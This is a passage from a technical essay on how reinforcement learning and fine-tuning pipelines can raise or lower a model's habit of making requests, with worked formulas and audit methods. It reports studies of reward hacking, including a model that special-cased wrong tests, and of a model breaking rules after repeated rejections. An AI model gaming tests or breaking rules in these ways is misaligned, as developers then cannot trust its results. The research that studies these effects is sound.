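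The penalties were still useful overall, since removing all of them lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points in the one model where Deng and colleagues compared training with and without them. Removing or reducing the penalty only on the tokens that did most damage to correct answers raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points over ordinary GRPO in five comparisons. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that use tools over several turns, and finds that the damage is greatest when the failed text resembles the successful text or when the model assigned the failed text a low probability.

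For a request, the consequences depend on how separate its wordings are. Start with the case where they are entirely separate, as in a lookup table. Suppose the model asks directly 70% of the time, politely 29% of the time, and not at all 1% of the time. In a group of eight, six rollouts ask directly and four of them pass, while two ask politely and both fail. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update changes the probabilities like this:

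| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| Polite request | 29.0% | 28.0% |
| No request | 1.00% | 0.99% |

The update mostly replaces one wording with the other. The total request rate barely changes, but a developer who searched the transcripts only for the polite wording would conclude that training was discouraging requests.

In a real model, the two wordings share words and internal states, so the penalty on the failed polite requests can also hold back the direct ones, and the reward for the direct ones can make the polite ones more likely. The size of this effect for requests is unknown, because Deng and colleagues studied only maths answers. Still, a developer shouldn't expect a model to drop one wording and leave a similar one untouched, or to shift neatly from one to the other.

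### The pull of a reference model

Some training adds a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The training objective becomes the reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. As Liu and colleagues explain, the penalty is common when a learned reward model supplies the rewards, because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data. Developers often drop the penalty when a program checks the answers.

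The penalty acts on the request even if every reward is the same. If the reference model asks with probability q, let θ_ref be the value of the dial at which p would equal q. For a single yes-or-no choice, differentiating the KL divergence gives a simple addition to the earlier formula:

expected push = p(1 − p) · [m₁ − m₀ − β(θ − θ_ref)]

Suppose the reference model's request rate is 20%, so θ_ref is −1.39, and the model in training now has a request rate of 50%, so θ is 0. If making a request doesn't affect the reward and β is 0.1, the push is 0.25 × (−0.139), or about −0.035. Training moves the request rate back towards 20% whether the environment grants or refuses requests. If the reference model's rate were 80%, the push would be +0.035, and a developer who had just begun granting requests might wrongly attribute the increase to the grants.

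If asking does raise the reward, the rate settles where the two forces balance, at

θ = θ_ref + (m₁ − m₀)/β

With a reward difference of 0.2 and β at 0.1, θ settles 2 above the reference value and the model ends up asking about 65% of the time. With β at 0.01, θ would settle 20 above the reference value and the model would ask practically every time. So a weak penalty restores an old habit only when the reward difference is small. If the code divides advantages by the standard deviation, the reward difference in these calculations must be divided by it too.

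### Behaviour that changes under random rewards

If training code assigns rewards at random, no behaviour can have a real association with reward, so the covariance formula predicts no change on average. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Spurious Rewards*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The share of answers containing Python code still rose, from 65% before training to as much as 95.6% during it. The model had no way to run this code, so it guessed the output.

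Accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. This gain is connected to the spread of code use, because the untrained model got 61% of its answers right when it used code and 28% when it didn't. Code use spread faster when Shao and colleagues rewarded every answer that contained the word "python", with over 99% of answers using code within 20 steps.

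A habit that was already frequent became nearly universal, even though the reward did not favour it. This is the most direct evidence that a request could become more common without earning extra reward.

Accuracy eventually rose whether each answer had a 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward, which suggests a more systematic cause than chance, though chance remains possible because random rewards still produce nonzero advantages in each group. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping is the cause. They showed that the average clipped update is not zero under random rewards, even though the advantages average zero, and that it favours text to which the model already assigned a high probability.

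To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the training code, and they used two setups that made only one update from each batch of rollouts, so that no ratio moved away from 1. None of these runs reproduced the spread of code over 650 steps. With other random seeds, however, runs without clipping sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, as they would if the changes were due to chance alone. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the February 2026 version they give clipping as the explanation.

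Chen and colleagues dispute this. They repeated the experiment with the same settings and no reference-model penalty, and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved in runs without clipping and sometimes fell in runs with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping.

The calculation is less decisive than it looks. Under random rewards, the larger part points in a different direction each time, so its total over n updates grows roughly with √n. The total of a correction that always pointed the same way would grow with n, so even if the correction were 17 times smaller, its total could match the larger part's after about 300 updates. The accuracy results are a stronger objection, though they measure accuracy, not the use of code.

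The two studies' findings are closer on the model's habits than on its accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that the model's outputs became steadily less varied with clipping and more varied without it. That fits the idea that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even if this doesn't always improve its answers.

Other papers try to explain the accuracy gains. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Random rewards did not reliably improve its accuracy on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

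Chen and colleagues reply that memorisation can't be the full explanation. A smaller Qwen model that had probably also seen the test questions didn't improve in the same way, while a distilled Llama model trained without clipping rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before its training broke down. The researchers think random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. But the Llama model's base and teacher models also showed signs of having seen the test, so this result doesn't rule out memorisation. A review from October 2026, *Checking the Checkers*, calls the question open.

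The change in habit also depends on the model. Shao and colleagues found that Llama models, which didn't write code for these problems before training, didn't start doing so during training. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random rewards made no significant difference to how often Qwen2.5-7B used code. So the rise from 65% to 95.6% shows what can happen to a common habit in one model, but we can't use it to estimate how often another model would make requests.

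The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a diagnostic control, and the same control would work for requests. It would compare repeated runs using real rewards with repeated runs using random ones, with the same policy on granting requests in both. If the request rate rises about as much with random rewards as with real ones, the reward that granted requests bring probably did not cause the rise.

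## Finding the training stages that have no baseline

Developers often save transcripts from a training run, keep the good ones and fine-tune a model on them. This fine-tuning can teach the model to make a request even if reinforcement learning had no net effect on how likely the request was.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict each next token of a transcript. Verma describes this as copying the path an expert took without learning why it was good. The model copies a request for ten more minutes along with the code that fixed the bug, whether or not the extra time helped. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) notes that the fine-tuning loss is equivalent to giving every token an advantage of +1.

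In the one-dial model, each transcript therefore moves θ by y − p. If a fraction q of the transcripts contain the request, the average is

push = q − p

This formula doesn't include the reward or whether the request was granted. Fine-tuning moves the model towards the request rate in the data, and the push reaches zero only when the two rates match. Suppose the model asks 60% of the time and the developer fine-tunes it on eight transcripts that all contain the request. GRPO would give the request no net push, as in group (c), but fine-tuning gives it a push of +0.4 and continues until the model asks almost every time, even if the environment refused all eight requests.

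### What filtering does to the request rate

Fine-tuning a model on its own transcripts need not change how often it asks. Suppose the developer samples 1,000 rollouts of the bug-fixing prompt and 600 contain the request. The rate in the fine-tuning data depends on which ones the developer keeps:

| What the developer keeps | With request | Without | Request rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600 | 400 | 60% |
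| Passes, if half of each kind pass | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Passes, if 70% with the request and 50% without it pass | 420 | 200 | 68% |
| Passes (half of each kind) that a quality judge also likes | 270 | 120 | 69% |

If success is unrelated to asking, filtering for success leaves the rate at 60% on average. With only 20 kept transcripts, though, chance typically moves the rate by about 11 points.

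If rollouts with the request pass more often, the filter raises the request rate by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) divided by the overall pass rate. The numerator is the same covariance formula as before, so success filtering pushes in the same direction as reinforcement learning, and more strongly on hard prompts, where the pass rate is low. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that averaging the updates from successful rollouts gives the gradient of the logarithm of the pass rate. Its method also subtracts the group's average update, so a request made in every rollout again cancels out.

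In the last row, the judge keeps 90% of the passing transcripts with a request and 60% of those without one, perhaps because it scores clear communication highly. Asking has no effect on success here, but the request rate still rises to 69%. If the developer repeats the cycle and the model's request rate matches the data each time, the rate reaches 77% after the second round and 92% after the fifth. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a verbal habit spread through fine-tuning data.

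### Moving transcripts to other prompts

The rate can rise much faster if the developer pairs the transcripts with prompts other than the ones that produced them. Suppose the model asks 60% of the time when a system prompt invites requests, and 5% of the time without that prompt. If the developer removes the system prompt from the transcripts before fine-tuning, the push is 0.60 − 0.05 = +0.55. The same thing happens when the transcripts come from another model that asks more often.

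Deleting every transcript that contains the request may not be enough. The August 2025 post *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment on coding tasks that each had one wrong test. A system prompt told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the wrong ones, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on them without the system prompt. The model then cheated more often than before training. When they kept the system prompt during training, cheating fell, as they expected.

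The formula q − p seems to predict a fall in both cases, since none of the data contained cheating. But the data did contain reasoning that leads to cheating: the model mentioned the test cases in half of the transcripts and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. Training on these transcripts probably taught the model to think about the tests more than it normally would without the system prompt, and that made it cheat more. Similarly, a transcript in which the model worries about running out of time but never asks for more could still teach it to ask.

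The experiment used only 146 transcripts and one kind of task. With GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, the same data reduced cheating, though by less than ordinary fine-tuning did. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* changes the prompt in the opposite direction. It generates responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, trains on them under prompts that permit it, and finds that models learn less misbehaviour. A developer could try the same method to make a request less common.

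### Training on successes only

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) uses success filtering as a complete training method. The model answers each prompt several times, the code keeps the answers with the highest reward, the model trains on those, and the process repeats. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares RAFT with methods that also learn from failures.

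They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct, on maths problems, with 1,024 prompts per round and four answers per prompt. RAFT++ is RAFT with the clipping described earlier and a correction for slightly outdated samples. Their version of Reinforce gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no baseline. Reinforce-Rej does the same but drops prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks, in per cent:

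| Method | Learns from failures? | Qwen | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO's accuracy on both models, so a developer has a good reason to use it, but accuracy alone shows little about what else it changes. The two methods differed more in how varied their outputs were. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but its outputs quickly became less varied, its progress slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on failures helps keep the model exploring.

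They did not measure habits such as requests, but a loss of variety is a warning sign that such habits may be changing too. When a model trains only on successes, each kept rollout strengthens whatever it contains, and Cheng and colleagues found that such updates go mainly to template and formatting words. If asking is unrelated to success, the updates still have no effect on the request rate on average. But they don't cancel within a group, so chance can move the rate further than it would with a baseline, as happens in policy-gradient training without one.

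Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's gain over Reinforce to GRPO ignoring prompts on which every answer is wrong. Removing these prompts from Reinforce clearly improved the LLaMA model's training reward, while removing the all-correct prompts had little effect. One of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. Subtracting the group mean also gives an all-wrong group zero advantage, but the version of Reinforce that did only this didn't improve.

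### Groups in which every reward is equal

GRPO learns nothing from a group that all passes or all fails. Some newer methods replace these groups, while others deliberately learn from them.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "dynamic sampling" to replace groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The code samples more prompts than it needs, discards these groups, and continues until the batch is full. Otherwise, as the model improves, more and more groups contribute nothing and the updates get noisier. Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes to the training of Qwen2.5-32B, and it raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 42 to 50.

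Discarding a group, like giving it zero advantage, has no direct effect on a request. In the groups that remain, the effect of a request made in every rollout cancels as usual. But discarding groups changes the mix of prompts. By a formula from Bay and Yearick, a prompt with pass rate s produces an equal-reward group of size G with probability s^G + (1 − s)^G. In groups of 16, the size used for DAPO, that probability is 44% for a prompt the model solves 95% of the time and almost zero for one it solves half the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for concentrating training on prompts of middling difficulty. Requests that the model makes on those prompts therefore have more influence on training.

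The exact test for discarding a group matters if the developer deducts a little reward for each request. In the earlier example with a deduction of 0.01, GRPO discouraged the request only because of groups in which every answer was correct. DAPO's rule counts correct answers, so it would discard those groups, and the rest would leave a push of +0.222 toward the request. A rule that discards groups only when their rewards are identical would keep the groups that discouraged the request, and training would still discourage it.

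Keeping equal-reward groups isn't always neutral either, because any penalty for departing from the reference model still applies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained on 190 problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts, and found that this penalty dominated the updates.

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, argue that discarding these groups wastes useful information. In their experiments, between about 30% and 99% of the prompts in a batch produced them. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups to GRPO but gives a positive advantage to every token in an all-correct group and a negative or zero one to every token in an all-wrong group:

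all correct: A = α·H

all wrong: A = −α·(H_max − H)

H is the entropy at that token, which measures how uncertain the model was about what to write next. H_max is the highest entropy in the rollout, and α is a scaling factor, usually 0.1. Tokens at uncertain points, where the reasoning could branch, get the largest rewards and the smallest penalties.

The following table shows what each method does to a request that all eight rollouts make, when the model's request rate is 90%. The RL-ZVP figures treat asking as a single yes-or-no token, which has an entropy of 0.33, and assume H_max is 2.

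| Method | All eight pass | All eight fail | Five pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DAPO's dynamic sampling | discarded | discarded | 0 |
| RAFT, keeping only passes | +0.100 | nothing kept | +0.063 |
| Reinforce with +1 and −1 | +0.100 | −0.100 | +0.025 |
| RL-ZVP | +0.003 | −0.017 | 0 |

RL-ZVP's entropy weighting keeps its pushes on a common request small, but they are no longer zero. If asking doesn't affect success, most of the non-zero pushes in the table still average out over many groups.

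RL-ZVP's penalty is an exception because H_max can depend on what the model writes after asking. Suppose H_max is 3 in rollouts with the request and 2 in rollouts without it. In all-wrong groups, the request then gets an advantage 0.1 lower than not asking does, although both kinds of rollout failed. Training discourages the request as if asking had reduced the reward by 0.1.

Le and colleagues compared RL-ZVP with GRPO on six maths benchmarks. RL-ZVP's average accuracy was 2.8 points higher with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points higher with an 8-billion-parameter model. It also beat dynamic sampling on average, even when dynamic sampling used 2.5 to 5 times as many rollouts. But the gain depended on α. On three of the benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 49.9% with α at 0.1 and 46.8% with α at 0.05, the same as GRPO. Replacing the entropy weights with a flat +1 or −1 gave 46.9%,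 but this also made most advantages much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

Other methods also learn from groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group mean with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1. If all eight rollouts pass, the baseline is 0.9, so each rollout scores 0.1 above it. *EP-GRPO* (2026) adds a second advantage that remains when the first is zero. So a developer can't assume that equal rewards mean no update just because the training code is based on GRPO.

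### Checking a pipeline

Someone auditing a training pipeline for these effects can work through three questions.

1. Which transcripts does the pipeline reuse? For each fine-tuning set, find out which model wrote the transcripts, under which system prompt, and which prompt accompanies them in training. Then count how often they contain the request and sample the current model on the training prompts. The difference between the two rates is the expected push.

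2. Which tokens does it train on? *Harness-Zero* (2026), which fine-tunes agents on transcripts that a reviewer has corrected, masks reasoning written from the reviewer's point of view. Masking the request itself removes the direct push on it, though the model still learns from the text around it. If the mask misses the environment's reply, the model learns to write "you have ten more minutes" itself.

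3. Which filters does it apply, and how does each one change the request rate? *OffSeeker* (2026) filtered transcripts of web research for tool errors, format, correct answers and overall quality as judged by a language model. Only the filter for correct answers measures success directly. If the environment reports refusals as tool errors, an error filter removes the refused requests. With 600 requests in 1,000 transcripts and half of them refused, the rate in the data falls from 60% to 43%. Granting every request would keep it at 60%, so here the developer's decision to grant does affect what the model imitates. Passing the filters doesn't make data safe to imitate, either. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter coding model on its own transcripts severely reduced its performance, even after filters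 for passing unit tests and for repetition.

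## Measuring the effect and choosing how to grant

The calculation predicts whether training should make a request more or less frequent, and a developer can test the prediction against the training logs. To do this, the developer defines the request so that a program can find it, logs every request and the environment's response, compares rewards for rollouts of the same prompt with and without the request, and tracks the request rate during training.

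### Auditing a training run

Requests are easiest to count when the model has to make them through a tool. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help when a task leaves out something they need. It gives the agents a tool called ask_human(), so every request appears in the log as a tool call.

Finding requests in free text takes a classifier, and someone has to check it by hand. Before training, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping assistant asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else, and a program that searched for question marks would have counted these offers as requests for information. Missing real requests also distorts the result. Suppose the model asks half the time, rollouts with a request score 0.20 higher, and the classifier misses 30% of requests.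 The rollouts with missed requests are then counted in the comparison group and raise its average, so the measured difference shrinks to about 0.15.

For each rollout, the log should record the prompt, the version of the model, the position of the request, what the model asked for, and whether the environment granted, refused or ignored it. It should also record each part of the reward separately, because many training runs add several scores together and the request may correlate with only one of them.

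The comparison uses p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Repeating the calculation for each part of the reward shows which part is responsible for the effect. Prompts on which the model always or never asks drop out because there are no responses of the other kind to compare.

The last step is to measure the request rate at regular intervals, both on prompts used in training and on prompts kept out of it. HiL-Bench trained Qwen3 32B to ask for help, giving +0.3 for a question about missing information, −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of missing information it had found. Training only on database queries also made the model better at asking for help on software tasks, and training only on software tasks made it better at asking on database queries, though both gains were smaller than on the kind of task used in training.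 HiL-Bench rewarded good questions directly, so the result is only weak evidence about granting requests, but it does show that a habit of asking can spread to tasks outside the training set.

It also helps to split the rate by type of prompt, because a single overall rate would hide differences between types. After Berant and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for each clarifying question, it answered directly more often but still asked many questions when the query was ambiguous.

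### OpenAI's goblin investigation

In April 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this kind, though it concerned a verbal habit rather than a request. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but the words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

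The words were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Those responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the other responses. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, so the concentration alone doesn't show that training caused this.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs to the same task that didn't. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out among the parts of the reward because it was higher for the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. This method compares m₁ with m₀ separately for each part of the reward. The 76.2% figure gives the direction of the effect in most datasets but not its size, which also depends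 on how much higher the scores were and how often the model used the words.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked the words through training with and without the prompt and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. In the one-dial model, raising θ by 0.7 roughly doubles the probability of a rare behaviour, whether it starts at 1% or at 0.01%. We would therefore expect equal proportional increases if training had raised one tendency that both conditions share.

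Fine-tuning probably spread the habit further. The reward made creature words more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts became fine-tuning data, and the fine-tuned model then used the words more readily. OpenAI found many examples of these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that its original search had been too narrow, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

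OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered those words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex's instructions not to mention such creatures unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

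OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from later models how much the reward alone contributed. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cleaner test. In its experiments, a model picks up a judge's hidden preference from the judge's scores. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges, a few per cent of the reward's variance, the model still learned the output format but no longer picked up the preference. A developer who suspects that one part of the reward is encouraging a request could run the same test.

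The goblin case shows that a same-task comparison can trace a habit to one part of the reward, and that a habit can spread well beyond the prompts where it was rewarded. A request could spread in the same way. But the case isn't evidence that granting a request reinforces it, because nobody granted the model anything for writing "goblin". The reward came from a grader that scored the text itself, so the closest parallel is a grader that gives a request a higher score for its wording.

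### Why logs alone can mislead

Models ask more when tasks are hard. TechRadar, reporting on a study by Anthropic, says that Claude asks about twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. Mixing easy and hard prompts in one comparison can therefore give the wrong sign. Here is an example with 1,000 rollouts of each kind:

| Prompts | Rollouts that ask | Pass rate if they ask | Pass rate if they don't |
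|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 95% | 90% |
| Hard | 600 | 30% | 20% |
| All together | 700 | 39% | 68% |

When both kinds of prompt are combined, the pass rate is 29 points lower for attempts that include the request than for those that don't. Within each kind, the pass rate is higher for attempts that include the request, so GRPO would reinforce the request on both. Comparing attempts at the same task avoids the mistake of relying on the combined figures.

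It still can't separate the effect of the grant from selection, so a developer can't use it to find out what would change if the environment stopped granting the request.

The developer can estimate g, the effect of a grant on reward, by choosing at random whether to grant each request. The estimate is the average reward after a grant minus the average reward after a refusal, among rollouts where the model made the request. Differences between rollouts with and without the request don't bias this estimate, because every rollout in the comparison contains the request.

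A more efficient version copies the environment. Khebour and Krishnaswamy did this to prepare a small model that decides when to ask. At each decision in 150 training episodes, they played out both asking and answering from the same point, using the same random seeds so that any difference came from the choice. A developer could copy a rollout just after a request, then grant the request in one copy and refuse it in the other. To measure the effect of asking at that point, the developer could instead copy the rollout just before the request and make the model ask in only one copy. Both methods require an environment that can be copied, and text the developer forces on the model may not resemble what it would have written.

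When the reward comes from a grader that reads the transcript, deleting the request and scoring the text again can mislead, because the rewrite may change other things too. *RATE* (2024) gives an example in which a language model rewrote a response to change whether it began with a vowel, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. But the rewrite had also fixed some typos. When the model rewrote the text again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had made no difference. The fair comparison is between the two rewrites. This method measures only the grader's reaction to the text, so it can't show how ten extra minutes affected the code.

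### Comparing separate training runs

Granting requests at random within one run measures how granting affects reward. Showing that granting changes what the model learns requires separate training runs that start from the same model and use the same prompts. Requests are always granted in one set of runs, never in another, and at random half the time in a third. The instructions to the model must be identical across runs, because telling it that requests will succeed could change how often it asks even before training begins.

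Suppose the grant raises the reward by 0.20, and rollouts that ask would otherwise score 0.05 lower than the rest. The difference m₁ − m₀ is then +0.15 if the environment always grants, +0.05 if it grants half the time and −0.05 if it never grants. At a request rate of 50%, the initial pushes are +0.0375, +0.0125 and −0.0125. The random runs should therefore end up between the other two, and their logs also provide an estimate of g.

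| Change in the request rate | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Rises most with "always", less with "random", least with "never" | Granting raises the reward and reinforces the request |
| Rises about equally in all three | Something other than the grant favours the request |
| Falls in all three, most slowly with "always" | The grant helps, but rollouts that ask score lower for other reasons |
| Falls fastest with "always" | The grant lowers the reward, as permission to stop may do |
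| Varies as much within each set of runs as between sets | There are too few runs to tell |

The experiment should use prompts on which the model makes a request about 20% to 80% of the time. A rate near 0% or 100% changes slowly under any granting policy, which could look like evidence that granting has no effect. The best measure is whether a rollout contains any request, because the model decides whether to make its first request before it learns how the environment will respond.

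Refusals may also affect the model's later behavior in a rollout. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), researchers rejected Gemma-3-27B-Instruct's answers to ordinary user requests. A judge rated the frustration in its final replies at 4.58 out of 10, compared with 0.33 in matched conversations without the rejections. After seven rejections, the model was also substantially more likely to break rules. The researchers rejected the model's answers, not its requests, but repeated refusals might similarly disrupt the rest of a rollout and lower its reward. A short, neutral refusal reduces this risk.

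As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model while granting its preference requests in some runs and refusing them in others. The closest training studies are about tools and clarifying questions, which test requests for help with a task. Studies of preferences have mostly tested finished models:

- *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) examines when models choose to leave a conversation. It notes that companies had already deployed this option, although no academic work had studied it in detail.
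- Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. They found preferences, such as one for leisure, that the models' training objectives don't explain, and the preferences were stronger in more capable models.

Neither study measured whether getting what it chose would make a model choose it more often after training.

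### How many rollouts and how many runs

To compare average rewards between two sets of rollouts, the number needed in each set, or arm, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward and δ is the difference to detect. The number 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference that is really there. Rewards of 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the rollouts pass. Detecting a difference of 0.05 then takes about 1,570 rollouts per arm. A difference of 0.10 takes about 390, and a difference of 0.02 takes about 9,800.

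A test may need more rollouts than these numbers suggest. In a test of random grants, only rollouts in which the model makes the request are useful. If the model asks 20% of the time, getting 1,570 granted requests and 1,570 refused ones takes about 15,700 rollouts. Comparing logged rollouts with and without the request also takes more rollouts when requests are rare. If the model asks 10% of the time, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 8,700 rollouts in total instead of 3,140. Copying the environment reduces the number needed to about 785 pairs if the rewards of the two copies have a correlation of 0.5.

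When comparing training runs, the sample size is the number of runs. A million rollouts from one run still show only one way training could have gone. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* gives the example of a model that earns the same reward whether it completes a task happily or in distress, yet whichever tendency it starts with can still grow during training. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's experiment, one GRPO run in five stopped asking second questions. If one run in five goes wrong in a way like this, an experiment with one run for each of the three policies has about a 49% chance of including at least one such run.

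The number of runs needed depends on how much the final request rate varies between runs with the same policy. If the standard deviation across runs is 10 percentage points, detecting a 20-point difference between two policies takes about six runs of each, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 17. These runs are expensive for a large model, so it makes sense to test random grants on a fixed model first. If the grant has no detectable effect on reward, there is less reason to run the full experiment.

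### Ways to grant a request without reinforcing it

A developer may want to grant requests before anyone has done these experiments. Four methods limit the reinforcement:

| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to every rollout alike | Extra reward only for rollouts that ask | Any other link between asking and reward | Paying for rollouts that didn't ask |
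| Grant outside training episodes | Any effect of the grant on a training reward | The push on requests made during training | The model can't use the benefit in its task |
| Grant after scoring | Any effect of the grant on that rollout's score | Selection, and a grader's reaction to the request | It works only for benefits the task doesn't need |
| Mask the request's tokens | The direct push on the request's words | Pushes from all the other text | Finding every request, and losing the chance to teach useful asking |

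Giving every rollout what some request removes the incentive to ask, as the earlier comparison of grant policies showed, but it can take much more computing. If 200 of 1,000 rollouts ask for ten more minutes, granting only those requests takes up to 2,000 minutes of computing, while giving all 1,000 the extra time takes up to 10,000.

Anthropic has granted a request outside training. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, after interviewing it about its preferences. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model wanted to keep sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic suggested a blog and the model agreed. Staff planned to post a weekly essay for at least three months, reviewing but not editing each one. If Anthropic doesn't train Opus 3 again, the grant can't reinforce anything in that model. But a later model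 could learn from the public essays if they end up in its training data.

Anthropic also lets some Claude models end a conversation as a last resort, after repeated attempts at redirection have failed or when the user asks for it. This request is also granted in deployment, but it can still affect training if the developer later trains on those conversations.

Even if the environment grants a request only after scoring, promising the grant earlier could affect the score. Suppose the model asks for a donation to charity, and the environment replies that it will donate $10 when the task is over. The model reads this promise while it is still working, so it might try harder, or less hard, as Mallen fears a satisfied model might. To rule this out, the environment has to give the same reply to every request or wait until the model has finished before replying.

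Masking removes less of the push than one might expect, because rollouts without the request also change how likely the model is to ask. At a request rate of 50% and a reward difference of 0.20, the total push is +0.05. Half of it comes from rollouts that ask and half from rollouts that don't. Leaving the request's tokens out of the update removes only the first half. In general, when the baseline is the prompt's average reward, the push that remains is

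p × p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

which is the original push multiplied by p. If the model asks 90% of the time, masking its requests leaves 90% of the push in place.

Masking can create a push where there was none, because the baseline no longer cancels out of the average. Suppose 90% of rollouts pass on an easy prompt whether or not they ask, the request rate is 50%, and the training code subtracts a batch mean of 0.5. Without a mask, the average push is zero. With the requests masked, the successful rollouts that asked no longer offset the successful ones that didn't, so the average push is −0.10, against asking. On a hard prompt where only 10% pass, it would be +0.10. A model trained this way could learn to ask less on easy tasks and more on hard ones, even though asking never affected its reward.

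One solution is to have the environment ask the model, at a fixed point in every rollout, whether it wants anything, and to mask the whole answer, yes or no. The update then has no direct effect on either answer. Indirect effects remain, because the reasoning before the answer may still be part of the update and the same words may appear elsewhere. In the masking test by Cheng and colleagues, other uncertain occurrences of a token raised its probability by about 3% on average in a single update.

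The developer can combine three of the methods by asking the question after the tests have run and leaving the whole exchange out of the update. The answer then can't affect the score, the grant can't help the rollout in which the model asked for it, and the update doesn't train the model on the words of the exchange. The developer still learns what the model asks for and can grant requests that are easy to meet. This adds one turn to each rollout, and it can't give the model ten more minutes on a task that is already over. The developer also has to remove the exchange before reusing the transcript for fine-tuning, which would otherwise teach the model to copy the request.

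## Whether a preference can strengthen when its request does not

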